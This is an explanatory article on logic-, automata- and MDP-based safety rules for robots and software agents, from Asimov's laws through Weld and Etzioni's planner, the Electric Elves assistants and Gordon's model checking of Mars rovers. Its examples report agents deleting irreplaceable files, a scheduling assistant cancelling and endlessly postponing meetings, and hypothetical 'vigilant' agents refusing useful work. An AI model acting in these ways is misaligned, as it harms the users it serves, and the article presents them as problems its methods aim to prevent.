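# Logic and finite-state automata as robot safety rules: how they work and where they stop working

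## What a machine-checkable safety rule is

A machine-checkable safety rule is a restriction on the behaviour of a robot or a computer program, stated precisely enough that another program can check whether a given course of action complies with it. From the late 1980s to the 2000s, control engineers, planning researchers and logicians developed several methods for writing and enforcing such rules. Some methods express the rules in formal logic, and others use finite-state automata, which are abstract machines that move between a limited number of states. All of these methods are symbolic, meaning that they represent the world, the available actions and the rules as explicit symbols that a program can reason over.

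Several of the researchers took their problem from science fiction. Isaac Asimov's short story "Runaround" (1942) introduced three laws that engineers build into every robot. A robot must not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless doing so would break the First Law. It must protect its own existence unless doing so would break either of the other two laws. Asimov later remarked that the laws held "just enough ambiguity" to keep new stories coming. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, Clarke (1993) treated the stories as a thought experiment about whether building these rules into a real robot would give engineers reliable control over it.

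The stories suggest that they would not, even when robots obey them. The laws don't define "harm", so a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as harm and tells people whatever they want to hear. The laws can also conflict. In "Runaround", a weak order draws a robot towards a source of danger while an unusually strong drive for self-protection pushes it back, so it circles at the distance where the two balance. Another story resembles an ordinary engineering fault, in which someone relaxes a specification for a sensible local reason and accidentally allows behaviour that nobody wanted. Robots keep "rescuing" workers from short and fairly harmless doses of gamma radiation, so officials obtain robots whose First Law lacks the clause about inaction. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight towards a person, because it could still catch the weight in time, but it would then have no duty to catch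 it.

Researchers who wanted working systems therefore treated the laws as a specification problem. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, put the question of how to formalise "harm" first on their list. Gordon (2011), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, a paper first published in 2000, judged the First Law too general to implement directly and proposed to replace it with properties that one can test on a particular system, such as never deleting a user's file. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, sketched what a formal First Law would have to look like. With "Ought" standing in for their special operator for obligation, it runs:

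∀x ∀y ∀p ((Robot(x) ∧ Human(y)) → (Injurious(p, y) → Ought(x, ¬p)))

The formula means that for every robot x, every human y and every state of affairs p, if p is injurious to y, then x ought to see to it that p does not hold. This also covers harm through inaction, since p can be anybody's doing. But a machine still has no way of telling whether Injurious(p, y) is true in a given case, so nearly all of the law's difficulty remains in that one symbol.

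### The parts of a checkable rule

Gordon's rule about files is easier for a computer to check than this formula because a computer can determine whether a file exists. Every symbolic method needs predicates that a computer can evaluate, a world model, a rule composed of those predicates, and a procedure that checks the rule against the model. A household robot that cooks can illustrate all four. Its owners impose a single rule: the stove is never on while no adult is in the kitchen.

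A predicate is a named property or relation that is true or false of given things. The kitchen example needs three: StoveOn(t), true when the stove is on at time t; Adult(x), true when person x is an adult; and InKitchen(x, t), true when x is in the kitchen at time t. Each must connect to something the robot can sense or look up. Here the robot can use a current meter on the stove, a camera, and a list of the adults in the household.

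First-order logic combines predicates with variables and two quantifiers, "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). In it the kitchen rule becomes:

∀t (StoveOn(t) → ∃x (Adult(x) ∧ InKitchen(x, t)))

At every time t, if the stove is on, then there is some x who is an adult and is in the kitchen. The logic also has rules of inference, with which a program can try to prove one formula from others. Suppose the robot's records contain two facts, that Maria is an adult and that she is in the kitchen at noon. A program can prove from them that some adult is in the kitchen at noon, but not that some adult is there at ten past. Bringsjord and colleagues explain that a counter-model establishes that there is no proof. A counter-model is a situation in which all the recorded facts are true and the conclusion is false, such as one in which Maria left at five past and no other adult was there. Failing to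 prove that an adult is present does not prove that the kitchen is empty, so the designer has to decide what the robot does when it can prove neither.

The world model formally describes the possible states and what each action or event changes. Only two facts matter for this rule, so the kitchen has four states. The table shows which state follows each one when the robot flips the stove switch, and when an adult enters an unattended kitchen or the last adult leaves.

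| State | After the robot flips the switch | After an adult enters or the last one leaves | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stove off, no adult | Stove on, no adult | Stove off, adult present | kept |
| Stove off, adult present | Stove on, adult present | Stove off, no adult | kept |
| Stove on, adult present | Stove off, adult present | Stove on, no adult | kept |
| Stove on, no adult | Stove off, no adult | Stove on, adult present | broken |

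This table is already a finite-state automaton, a machine with finitely many states and labelled transitions between them. The rule can also be written as an automaton, with two states, "kept" and "violated". It starts in "kept" and takes the current state of the kitchen as input at each step. If the input is "stove on, no adult", it moves to "violated"; otherwise it stays where it is. It never leaves "violated", so later compliance doesn't undo a violation. Suppose an adult enters, the robot turns on the stove, and the adult leaves to answer the door. The automaton stays in "kept" through the first two events and moves to "violated" on the third.

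Temporal logic offers a third notation (after quantifiers and automata) and usually the shortest. It adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, so that explicit times like t drop out of the formula:

always ¬(stove on ∧ no adult in the kitchen)

A rule of this form, that something never happens, is an invariance property. A response property instead requires that every trigger is eventually followed by a particular response, as in "Whenever the stove is on, it is eventually off again." However long the stove has been burning, somebody might still turn it off a minute from now, so no finite record of the kitchen can prove that the rule was broken. The two-state automaton above cannot express this rule because there is no moment at which it should move to "violated". Adding a deadline makes the rule an invariance property, such as "The stove never burns for more than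 two hours without a break", and a designer trying to prevent fires would presumably want the deadline anyway.

### Checking the rule

Model checking automatically searches the reachable states of a finite model to see whether a property holds. Gordon describes it as essentially brute force, since the program visits every state the system can reach from its starting point. The search ends because the number of states is finite. The result is either "yes", or "no" with a counterexample, which is a sequence of events that breaks the property.

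Suppose the robot plans to wait until an adult is in the kitchen, turn on the stove, cook, and turn the stove off. This plan fails because the search starts from "stove off, no adult" and reaches "stove on, no adult" in three events: an adult enters, the robot turns on the stove, and the adult leaves.

But the robot does not control the adults. Ramadge and Wonham's 1989 survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, divides events into controllable ones, which a supervising program can prevent, and uncontrollable ones, such as a machine breaking down, which it cannot. A supervisor can hold a system to a desired set of behaviours only if no uncontrollable event leads out of that set. If one does, the designer must shrink the set, and the theory guarantees a single largest subset that a supervisor can enforce. In the kitchen, the adult may leave at any moment while the stove is on, so the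 designer must remove the state "stove on, adult present", which means the robot can never be allowed to turn on the stove.

A designer can avoid this result only by changing the model or the rule. To change the model, the designer could install a cut-off that turns off the stove the instant the last adult leaves, and treat leaving and switching off as one event. The guarantee then depends on the cut-off working. To change the rule, the designer could allow the stove to stay on for ten seconds after the last adult leaves, giving the robot enough time to react. Neither change follows from the logic, but the logic does show, before anyone uses the stove, that the owners' rule conflicts with their wish for hot food.

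A checking procedure is sound if every plan that passes obeys the rule in the model, and complete if every plan that obeys the rule passes. A procedure that rejects every plan is sound but useless. Soundness matters more for safety, and designers often give up some completeness to get an answer in reasonable time. Weld and Etzioni say in a footnote that their test is too cautious in certain cases, which keeps it sound but may exclude acceptable plans. They believed that restoring completeness would take exponential time in the worst case. (Gordon also calls some automata "complete", but means that they have a transition for every action that can occur.) Soundness and completeness are relative to the model, so if the list of adults includes a child by mistake, a sound procedure will pass plans that leave the child alone with a lit stove.

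### Where in the robot's operation the rule applies

A designer can enforce the rule during planning, on a finished plan, or just before each action. The choice affects how much computation the check takes and which violations it can catch.

During planning, the program that assembles the robot's actions, called the planner, tests each action before adding it to the plan. If someone asks the kitchen robot for soup, the planner checks the action of turning on the stove against the rule. The action would break the rule in an unattended kitchen, so the planner either adds a step to fetch an adult or searches for a cold recipe. Weld and Etzioni apply their rules at this stage. They assume, among other things, that the agent is the only cause of change in its world, which is false if an adult can leave the kitchen.

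A check on a finished plan can account for those wandering adults if the world model contains them, because the search covers every sequence of events that the model allows. It can also expose conflicts between several robots whose individual plans look harmless, which is one reason Gordon's agents use it. The check produces a verdict and a counterexample, but a person or another program still has to repair the plan.

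The remaining option is to test each action just before the robot performs it, which lets the check use current sensor readings instead of predictions. Bringsjord and colleagues take the strictest version of this approach and require a proof that the action is permissible. Weld and Etzioni had considered having an agent prove each action harmless in a general temporal logic, and dismissed the idea as elegant but computationally intractable. Gordon has a different objection, that blocking an action at run time does not ensure that the rest of the plan is any good. For example, a robot blocked from turning on the stove could be left with a pan of raw chicken.

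Run-time blocking also has a limit in principle. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) worked out which rules a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a system as it runs. As Basin and colleagues (2012) summarise the result, these are the rules that can be described as safety properties, which roughly means that every breach shows up in some finite stretch of behaviour. The kitchen rule is a safety property, but "eventually off again" is not, because a monitor waiting for a breach would wait forever. Even for the kitchen rule, a check on the robot's own actions comes too late in the important case, where the robot turns on the stove when that is allowed and another person's later movement causes the breach.

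Designers can combine these points of enforcement by doing all the reasoning in advance to compute a supervisor, which then acts at run time. Ramadge and Wonham illustrate this with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each one-way door admits only the cat or only the mouse, and the supervisor can shut all but one of the doors. The two animals must never occupy the same room, and it must always remain possible for both to return to their starting rooms. The model has 25 combinations of cat and mouse positions, but the supervisor needs only two states. At the start, both animals may move. Once the cat leaves its room, the supervisor confines the mouse to its own room. If the mouse leaves first, the supervisor confines the cat and lets the mouse enter only rooms it can return from.

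### A short chronology, 1987 to 2006

The earliest of these papers came from control engineers. Ramadge and Wonham (1987), *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, appeared in the *SIAM Journal on Control and Optimization* in January 1987, and their survey followed two years later. Clarke's study of Asimov's laws appeared in two parts in *IEEE Computer*, in December 1993 and January 1994, and Weld and Etzioni presented their "call to arms" to the AI community later in 1994. Gordon's paper on agents that learn and Schneider's paper on security policies both appeared in 2000. Schneider's paper came from computer security and did not discuss robots. Bringsjord and colleagues' proposal for hospital robots is dated 16 May 2006.

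## Planning under rules against harm

"The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)", a 1994 paper by Weld and Etzioni, describes two agents that carry out their orders but do so much harm that their users would have preferred them to do nothing. A construction robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. A "softbot", or software robot, is told to bring disk usage below 90 per cent and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up.

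One remedy is to give the agent a utility function, which scores every state of the world, and have it look for the plan with the best outcome. Weld and Etzioni decided against this because finding the best plan can require examining every plan. They also rejected engineering an agent's reactions so carefully that it needs no planning, because engineers would have to repeat that work for every goal, and again for every user with a different notion of harm. Their agent instead accepts any plan that reaches the goal and breaks no rule. The rules can express less than a utility function, but they fit into an ordinary planner.

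The classical planner receives a description of the initial state, a goal, and a list of actions with their preconditions and effects. It picks a condition that the goal requires, finds an action that achieves it, adds the action to the plan, and treats the action's preconditions as further goals. It may leave the order of some actions open, and the plan then obeys a rule only if every permitted order obeys it.

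### Two kinds of rule

The stricter kind of rule is dont-disturb(C), where C is a logical sentence that may contain variables. Suppose the plan consists of n actions. W₀ describes the world at the start, and Wⱼ describes it after action number j. A substitution θ puts particular things in place of the variables in C, and the symbol ⊨ means that a description of the world logically implies a sentence. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every θ:

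if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

In other words, every instance of C that held at the start must still hold after every action. The rule that would have saved the documents is:

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

The rule requires that each f either have a copy on tape or exist as a file on the disk. Every file on the disk meets the second condition at the start. If the softbot deletes a file that has no tape copy, neither condition holds, and the plan has broken the rule.

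This is too strict for many everyday requirements. An agent that searches through compressed mail has to uncompress some files along the way, and the user only minds if they stay that way. For such cases Weld and Etzioni define restore(C), which looks only at the final state Wₙ and makes an exception for the user's goal G. For every θ:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

Under restore(compressed(f)), a file that was compressed at the start must be compressed again at the end, unless the goal contradicts this, for example when the user has asked for that file to be uncompressed.

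Weld and Etzioni call an agent "safe" if it always obeys its dont-disturb rules and "tidy" if it always obeys its restore rules. They rank safety above the user's goal and the goal above tidiness. A softbot should therefore refuse to free disk space if it can do so only by deleting valuable documents, but it should carry out an order even if it has to leave a file uncompressed. Under the formal definition, an agent that breaks a restore rule still counts as tidy only if the goal logically contradicts that rule, so an agent that makes an unavoidable mess as a side effect follows the ranking but isn't tidy.

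### Testing an action and repairing the plan

Before the planner adds an action, it checks each of the action's effects against every dont-disturb rule. The function "violation" takes an effect E and a rule's sentence C, and returns the condition under which E would make C false. If the effect is ¬P and the sentence is P ∨ Q, the function returns ¬Q, because making P false breaks the rule only when Q is also false. A result of "false" means the effect can never break the rule, and "true" means it always does.

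Suppose the softbot has to reduce disk usage and its planner proposes the command "rm paper.tex", which deletes a document. Checking the command's effect, ¬isa(paper.tex, file), against the backup rule gives the condition ¬written.to.tape(paper.tex), which means the deletion does harm if the document has no copy on tape. Because the result is not "false", the planner must apply one of four repairs before continuing.

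It can *disavow* the threat if the effect was already true in the initial state, since the action then appears to change nothing. This doesn't work here because paper.tex exists at the start.

The planner can *confront* the threat if the action produces the harmful effect E only when some condition S holds. It adds ¬S as a new goal, to be true when the agent performs the action. For example, a clean-up command might delete paper.tex only if the file is in a temporary folder, and the planner could make sure the file is somewhere else when the command runs. Plain "rm" has no such condition, so confronting fails too.

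The planner can *evade* the threat by ensuring that the condition returned by the violation function is false after the action. It works out what must be true before the action for that condition to be false afterward, a calculation known as goal regression. Deleting a file from the disk doesn't affect the tape, so paper.tex must already be on the tape when the command runs. This becomes a new goal, which the planner meets by adding a step that archives the file.

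The planner can instead *refuse* the action and go back to look for another way to free space. In this example, it either archives paper.tex before deleting it or leaves it alone.

As written, the condition for disavowing a threat is too permissive for rules that contain an "or". Suppose paper.tex starts out on the tape but not on the disk, and the user wants a blank tape and an emptier disk. Erasing the tape threatens the backup rule, so the planner evades the threat by copying the document to the disk first. It then adds a step that deletes the disk copy to save space. This step's effect, that paper.tex is not on the disk, was already true in the initial state, so the planner disavows the threat and the document is lost. Yet the rule held for paper.tex at the start, because the file was on the tape, and no longer holds at the end. A safe condition would require the relevant instance of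 the whole rule to have been false at the start. For a rule that consists of a single predicate, the two conditions are the same, so the problem does not arise.

The test is quick. Each call to the violation function takes O(ec) time, so the time grows at most in proportion to e times c, where e is the number of literals in the action's effects and c is the number in the rule. A literal is a single predicate or its negation, and the rule's literals are counted after a program has rewritten it in conjunctive normal form, as a series of "or" clauses joined by "and". Deleting paper.tex has one literal in its effects and the backup rule has two literals, so e is 1 and c is 2. The time needed for repairs is also manageable. Refusing takes constant time, disavowing takes time proportional to the size of the initial description, and confronting takes time proportional to the size of the condition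 S. Evading takes as long as the goal regression.

These figures cover one step of planning, and the planner may need any number of steps. Refusing an action leaves fewer options to search, which can speed up the planner, but it can also rule out the short plans and leave only long ones. In the worst case, the planner never stops. Weld and Etzioni's claim to detect harm in polynomial time therefore covers only recognising a threat, not finding a safe plan. Ordinary planning may also never stop, and they point out that safe planning is still a standard planning problem.

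### Why the rules never conflict with one another

The owners of the kitchen robot might write a dozen rules over the years without noticing that two of them conflict. If each rule requires some condition to hold throughout a period of time, no program can reliably detect such conflicts. Such a program would have to determine whether an arbitrary set of first-order formulas can all be true together, and logicians have proved that no general procedure can do this.

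Any set of dont-disturb rules is consistent, so the problem disappears. An agent that does nothing obeys all of them, because in a world where only the agent causes change, whatever held at the start still holds. Weld and Etzioni give the example dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)), which would be a contradiction as an ordinary requirement but which they read as a legitimate instruction not to change whether P is true of anything. This reading requires applying the definition to P(x) and ¬P(x) separately. The rule would require nothing if the definition were applied to the whole conjunction, which is never true at the start. The rules can still make a particular goal unreachable, in which case the agent refuses the order.

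The agent has no duty to remove a hazard that already exists. Weld and Etzioni give the example of a rule that nobody else may read the files of a user called Gore. If one of his files is already readable when the agent receives its command, the agent need not protect it.

This could be serious in the kitchen. Suppose the stove is already on and no adult is present when the robot is ordered to set the table. The kitchen rule is false at the start, so dont-disturb places no restriction on the stove throughout the plan. The robot may leave the stove on, or even turn it off and then on again, because the definition compares each later state only with the initial one. If the kitchen rule were written as an invariance property, the initial state itself would violate it.

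The agent also takes the current state as its starting point for each new command. If somebody erases a backup tape between two commands, the loss is part of the initial state for the second. An owner who wants the agent to repair such damage has to make that a goal.

### Where tidying up can fail

The planner handles restore rules in two phases. It first looks for a safe plan that reaches the goal, ignoring the restore rules. It then applies the violation function to each action in that plan again, this time with the restore rules, and adds a clean-up goal wherever an action undoes something that held at the start. For a softbot that has to print a compressed file, the first phase produces "uncompress, print" and the second adds "compress".

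The clean-up actions may make a new mess. Wiping crumbs off a countertop can dirty a clean floor, so the planner tests these actions too. It may then add a step to sweep the floor, or arrange to catch the crumbs as they fall. If it runs out of ways to meet a clean-up goal, it drops that goal and tries the next.

This procedure's weakness is that the first phase can choose an action whose effects nothing can reverse. For example, a robot might be able to open a parcel by untying the string or cutting it, under a restore rule that the string be in one piece. If the first phase chooses cutting, the second can't repair the string, even though untying it would have satisfied the rule. The planner could reconsider its earlier choice, but it might then have to search through every way of reaching the goal.

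Weld and Etzioni report that this did not happen in the cases they investigated, for two reasons. First, most actions in software and in kitchens are reversible, partly because people have designed these environments to be easy to tidy. Second, clean-up goals rarely interfere with one another, so the planner can usually meet them one at a time, in any order, without undoing earlier work. If both conditions hold, the extra work grows only in proportion to the length of the original plan. However, the second reason is a conjecture, and Weld and Etzioni, who designed the method, also chose the settings for the examples. If a clean-up goal is impossible to meet, the planner may again search forever.

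Some tasks also use things up permanently. Weld and Etzioni give the example of making an omelette, where a restore rule for the eggs would be pointless and the useful question is how many the cook may break. They suggest another kind of rule, "min-consume", which would require the agent to use as little of a valuable resource as possible. But the agent may then have to examine every plan to find the one that uses the least, which is the difficulty that made them avoid utility functions.

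### What the planner has to know

The guarantee depends on assumptions that were standard in classical planning. The agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, and nothing else changes the world while the agent works. Its actions are indivisible, and their effects are fully predictable. Each action's description lists every change the action makes.

The safe plan for paper.tex, which archives the document and then deletes it, can fail if any one of these assumptions is false. If the softbot's records wrongly show a copy on tape, the planner leaves out the archiving step. If another user overwrites the tape between the two steps, the deletion destroys the only remaining copy. If the archiving command fails, the plan still deletes the only copy. And if deleting paper.tex also stops another document from compiling, but the command's description omits this, the violation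 function cannot check that effect against the rules.

The requirement to list every change is harder to meet than it may seem, because the person describing an action has to foresee its indirect effects. In a world of toy blocks, for example, moving block A from B to C leaves B clear. A general definition of "clear" as having nothing on top would cover this case, but Weld and Etzioni ban such definitions, so the description of the move has to state separately that B becomes clear. The ban lets them avoid the ramification problem, the difficulty of working out an action's indirect effects.

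Weld and Etzioni did not claim to have found the right way to formalise harm. The open question they emphasised most was how to weaken the assumptions of a static world and complete information.

### Harm through inaction

Neither dont-disturb nor restore covers the First Law's clause about inaction. Weld and Etzioni call an agent "vigilant" if it prevents people from harming themselves. They consider the familiar prompt to confirm deleting all of one's files a primitive form of vigilance.

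They propose adding an argument that names whose behaviour the rule covers. If the argument is "self", the rule means what it meant before. If it is "Sam", the agent would try to stop Sam from breaking the safety rules and would clean up after him. If it is "everyone", the agent would do this for all other agents.

They then raise several objections to their own proposal. The agent has no representation of what other people are trying to do, so it might undo changes that somebody made on purpose. It also can't easily tell when a person has finished, and might put away the flour while the cook is still baking. They expect users to find vigilance extremely annoying. Finally, an agent with incomplete information in a complicated world could turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers it might prevent.

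This last problem is hard to fix by rewording the rule. An agent banned from causing harm only has to test the effects of its own proposed actions, but an agent required to prevent harm would have to watch for any possible danger and decide which ones deserve its attention. Deciding that means weighing probabilities and costs, which Weld and Etzioni had left out to keep their planner simple.

### Planning when outcomes are uncertain

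In *Revisiting Asimov's First Law: A Response to the Call to Arms*, Pynadath and Tambe (2001) dropped the assumption that every action has a predictable result. They combined safety rules with a Markov decision process (MDP), which lists the possible states and actions, gives the probability of each next state after each action, and assigns rewards and costs. The solution to an MDP is a policy, which specifies an action for every state. The standard way to compute one, value iteration, repeatedly updates an estimate of the total reward the agent can expect from each state onwards.

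The method grew out of the Electric Elves, a system of software assistants at the University of Southern California. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) describes the system and gives the algorithm and its proof. Each researcher had an assistant called Friday that could postpone meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch. In an early version that learned from users' past choices, one Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, and another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. The designers replaced this version with an MDP that took into account how harmful such mistakes would be.

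The designers' estimates of costs and probabilities could still be wrong, and users often knew better, though few could have expressed what they knew as a reward function. Users could therefore impose four kinds of constraint. The agent must have probability 0 of ever reaching a forbidden state, or of ever taking a forbidden action in the state where it is forbidden. For required states and required actions, the probability must be 1. Some users protected their lunch by forbidding their Fridays to move any meeting to noon. Others forbade Friday, in certain situations, to do anything except ask them.

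To enforce the constraints, the algorithm keeps three values for each state instead of one:

- F, a flag that is true if the policy might break a prohibition from this state onwards;
- N, the set of requirements that the policy is sure to meet from this state onwards;
- U, the expected reward.

The algorithm works backwards through the model, flagging an action if the action or the current state is forbidden, or if any possible next state is already flagged. It adds a requirement to N if the agent meets it immediately or if every possible next state guarantees it. When the algorithm compares two actions, it ranks an unflagged action above a flagged one, whatever the rewards. If the flags are equal, it chooses the action that guarantees more requirements, and it uses expected rewards only to break a remaining tie.

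Suppose that in the paper.tex example archiving fails one time in twenty, and the forbidden state is the one in which the document exists neither on tape nor on disk. Deleting the document before archiving it leads to that state, so that action is flagged. Archiving either produces a tape copy or leaves the state unchanged, and neither outcome is flagged. If losing the document is the only prohibition and freeing space earns a large enough reward, the policy is to archive, check the result, try again if necessary, and delete only when the copy exists. The document is never lost, even though any attempt to archive it can fail. A classical planner that assumed archiving always succeeds would have deleted the document after one attempt.

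Scerri and colleagues prove that an agent following the computed policy has probability 0 of breaking a prohibition exactly when its starting state isn't flagged. The proof sorts states by the smallest number of steps in which the agent could break a prohibition, and shows that the algorithm flags all of these states and no others. A similar result covers requirements. If the user in the same example *requires* a tape copy, repeated attempts will produce one with probability 1 in the long run, but the algorithm treats the requirement as unmet because no fixed number of attempts is certain to be enough.

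The guarantee holds only if the model includes every outcome that can really happen, so Weld and Etzioni's requirement to list every effect becomes a requirement to list every possible effect. For prohibitions the exact probabilities don't matter, because the flag spreads along any transition whose probability is greater than zero. Suppose archiving really fails 10 per cent of the time. If an engineer enters the failure rate as 1 per cent, the policy is no less safe, but if the engineer enters zero, the policy may delete the only copy despite a proof that it can't.

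An MDP also assumes that the agent can observe its current state, even if it is uncertain about what will happen next. Friday used its user's location as a clue to whether the user would be on time, but its information about that location was uncertain. A constraint that applies "when the user is in the office" therefore takes effect when the system records the user as being there.

Some situations may have no policy that satisfies every prohibition. If every available action has some chance of leading to a forbidden state, the algorithm flags them all and goes on to compare requirements and rewards. The flag doesn't record the size of the risk, so the algorithm can choose an action with a 50 per cent chance of disaster over one with a one-in-a-million chance if the riskier action has a higher expected reward. The designer can reduce this danger by also giving the disaster a large penalty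 in the reward function. The algorithm does detect that no fully safe policy exists, so the agent can notify the user.

Rules can also conflict again, because these constraints are absolute and don't depend on the initial state. One user could require a state that another forbids. The algorithm then enforces the prohibition and violates the requirement, though a designer can reverse this priority. An agent can also start in a forbidden state and so break the rule before it acts.

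Constraints add a modest amount of computation. The time for each round of value iteration grows linearly with the number of constraints, and constraints can even shorten the calculation by ruling out options early. The model for a single meeting had 2,800 states, mostly because it divided time so finely. But it treated each decision in isolation, and Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that an agent would generally have to make many decisions at once and could not ignore how they interact.

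Ten researchers used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings in that time. Scerri and colleagues report that the agents never repeated the serious mistakes of the earlier version. This is better evidence than the hypothetical cases in the 1994 paper, since the agents ran around the clock among people who mostly kept their usual routines, though some began arriving a minute or two early in case their agent treated them as late and postponed the meeting. But the result supports the probabilistic model more than the safety constraints, because Scerri and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model's penalties, which were high for a wrong cancellation and lower for one long postponement than for many short ones.

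## Robot plans as finite-state automata, and how they are checked

Weld and Etzioni's planner produces a list of actions that ends when the agent reaches its goal. Many robots have no such end point. A planetary rover, for example, has to keep collecting samples and reacting to other machines for as long as it works. Gordon therefore wrote each robot's plan as a finite-state automaton, which can run forever even though its description is finite. The states divide the robot's task into subtasks, and designers can write plans for several robots separately and combine them later. The drawbacks are that researchers knew much more about generating classical plans automatically, and that a set of if-then rules can often express the same behaviour more compactly. But the interactions between such rules make them very hard to verify, whereas engineers in safety-critical industries already verified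 automata routinely.

### Two rovers and a lander

Gordon's running example resembles the Pathfinder mission to Mars. A far rover, F, collects samples and data and delivers them to an intermediary rover, I, which delivers them to a lander, L. The lander transmits data to Earth. F is always in one of two states, COLLECTING or DELIVERING. I is either RECEIVING or DELIVERING, and L is TRANSMITTING, PAUSING or RECEIVING.

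At each time step, every robot chooses an action that its current state allows, observes what the others did, and moves to its next state. F can take the actions F-collect and F-deliver, I can take I-receive and I-deliver, and L can take L-transmit, L-pause and L-receive. The lander's next state depends on its own action and on the intermediary rover's:

| Lander's state | Lander's action | Next state after I-receive | Next state after I-deliver |
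|---|---|---|---|
| TRANSMITTING | L-transmit | RECEIVING | TRANSMITTING |
| TRANSMITTING | L-pause | PAUSING | TRANSMITTING |
| PAUSING | L-pause | RECEIVING | TRANSMITTING |
| RECEIVING | L-receive | TRANSMITTING | RECEIVING |

Formally, a plan is a triple S = (V, M, V₀). V is the finite set of states, and V₀ is the set of initial states. M gives each ordered pair of states (v, w) a transition condition, a logical expression that is true of exactly those combinations of actions that take the robot from v to w. For the lander, M(TRANSMITTING, PAUSING) is I-receive ∧ L-pause. If no combination takes the robot from v to w, the condition is always false and the automaton has no transition there.

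The plan allows an infinite sequence of actions x₀, x₁, x₂, … if there is a sequence of states v₀, v₁, v₂, … such that:

v₀ ∈ V₀, and xᵢ satisfies M(vᵢ, vᵢ₊₁) for every i

Here each xᵢ is a joint action, with one action from each robot. The plan's language, Lang(S), is the set of all sequences the plan allows. A plan satisfies a rule if every sequence in its language satisfies the rule.

Once all the robots have acted, each one has exactly one next state. But the plan does not determine which allowed action each robot chooses, since that may depend on sensor readings or other criteria that Gordon leaves out. The language contains the results of every possible choice, so a rule that holds for the whole language holds whatever the robots choose.

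### Combining the plans

Gordon gives the three robots two rules. P1 is an invariance property, which prevents the lander from taking in new data while it is sending old data to Earth:

P1: always ¬(I-deliver ∧ L-transmit)

P2 is a response property. If the far rover delivers something, the lander must eventually receive:

P2: always (F-deliver → eventually L-receive)

Both rules concern several robots, so a program has to check them against the product automaton, which describes all three robots running together. Each of its states is a combination of one state from each plan, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 joint states. There are also 12 joint actions, because the robots have two, two and three actions. A joint action takes the product from one joint state to another only if it satisfies the transition conditions in all three plans at once:

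M((f, i, l), (f′, i′, l′)) = M_F(f, f′) ∧ M_I(i, i′) ∧ M_L(l, l′)

For example, if the robots are in the joint state (COLLECTING, RECEIVING, TRANSMITTING) and perform F-deliver, I-receive and L-transmit, they move together to (DELIVERING, DELIVERING, RECEIVING).

The lander's plan does not satisfy P1 on its own because, as the table shows, it has a transition for the case where the intermediary rover delivers while the lander is transmitting. The intermediary rover's plan has one too. P1 can hold only because the three plans, running together from their initial states, never reach a joint state where the intermediary rover is DELIVERING and the lander is TRANSMITTING. Gordon remarks that even though the plans are tiny, most readers would find it difficult or impossible to tell from the diagrams whether the rules hold. Using her model checker, she found that both rules hold.

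The lander can give the response that P2 requires without receiving anything. In one of Gordon's example sequences, the lander performs L-receive, which counts as the response, while the intermediary rover is still taking samples from the far rover. To be sure that the lander gets something, a designer would have to check a stronger rule, in which the response is I-deliver ∧ L-receive.

### Searching for a forbidden action

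To check an invariance property, the program starts from each initial state and explores the product automaton by depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can before backing up to try another. In each joint state, it checks whether the robots could take a forbidden joint action and reports an error if they could. It then follows every other possible action to its next state, skipping states it has already visited. P1 forbids only two of the twelve joint actions, one in which the far rover is collecting while the other two robots break the rule and one in which it is delivering.

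If a violation is possible, the search will find one. Every sequence in the language begins in an initial state, so the robots can take a forbidden action only in a state that the search reaches. The program visits each of the 12 joint states at most once and checks at most 12 joint actions in each, for a maximum of 144 state-action combinations.

Suppose a designer makes a mistake in the first row of the lander's table, so that after L-transmit and I-receive the lander stays in TRANSMITTING. The search now finds a violation of P1 in two steps:

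1. From (COLLECTING, RECEIVING, TRANSMITTING), the robots perform F-deliver, I-receive and L-transmit. They move to (DELIVERING, DELIVERING, TRANSMITTING).
2. The intermediary rover performs I-deliver, the only action it has in that state, and the lander performs L-transmit.

This sequence, called a counterexample, shows that the plans allow a violation, though the real robots might never commit it, since the lander could choose L-pause in the second step. The designer can replay the sequence to find the faulty transition. Gordon cites a real case in which a model checker found an error in a system meant to make buildings more resistant to earthquakes. The error would have made the vibrations worse.

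### Searching for a response that never comes

No single action breaks P2, so the program has to look for an endless sequence in which the lander never responds. Gordon uses a general method called automata-theoretic model checking. Instead of checking directly that every sequence obeys the rule P, the program builds an automaton for ¬P, which accepts exactly the sequences that violate P. The plan S satisfies the rule if the two automata have no sequence in common:

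Lang(S) ∩ Lang(¬P) = ∅

For P2, the automaton for ¬P can have three states. It stays in "waiting" until the far rover delivers. If the lander does not receive in the same step, the automaton moves to "unanswered" and stays there until the lander performs L-receive, which moves it permanently to "answered". Gordon calls "unanswered" a "bad" state. The automaton accepts a sequence only if it is in a bad state infinitely often, a criterion from the logician J. Richard Büchi. A delay therefore violates P2 only if it never ends.

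The program then forms the product of this automaton and the robots' plans. The product here has at most 12 × 3 = 36 states. The program runs a depth-first search from the initial states, and whenever it reaches a bad state, it starts a second search from there for a path back to that state. If it finds one, the robots could repeat this cycle forever, so the plan violates the rule. If no reachable bad state lies on a cycle, the plan is safe, because with finitely many states, a run can visit bad states infinitely often only by returning to one of them. Gordon notes that the model checker Spin uses this algorithm.

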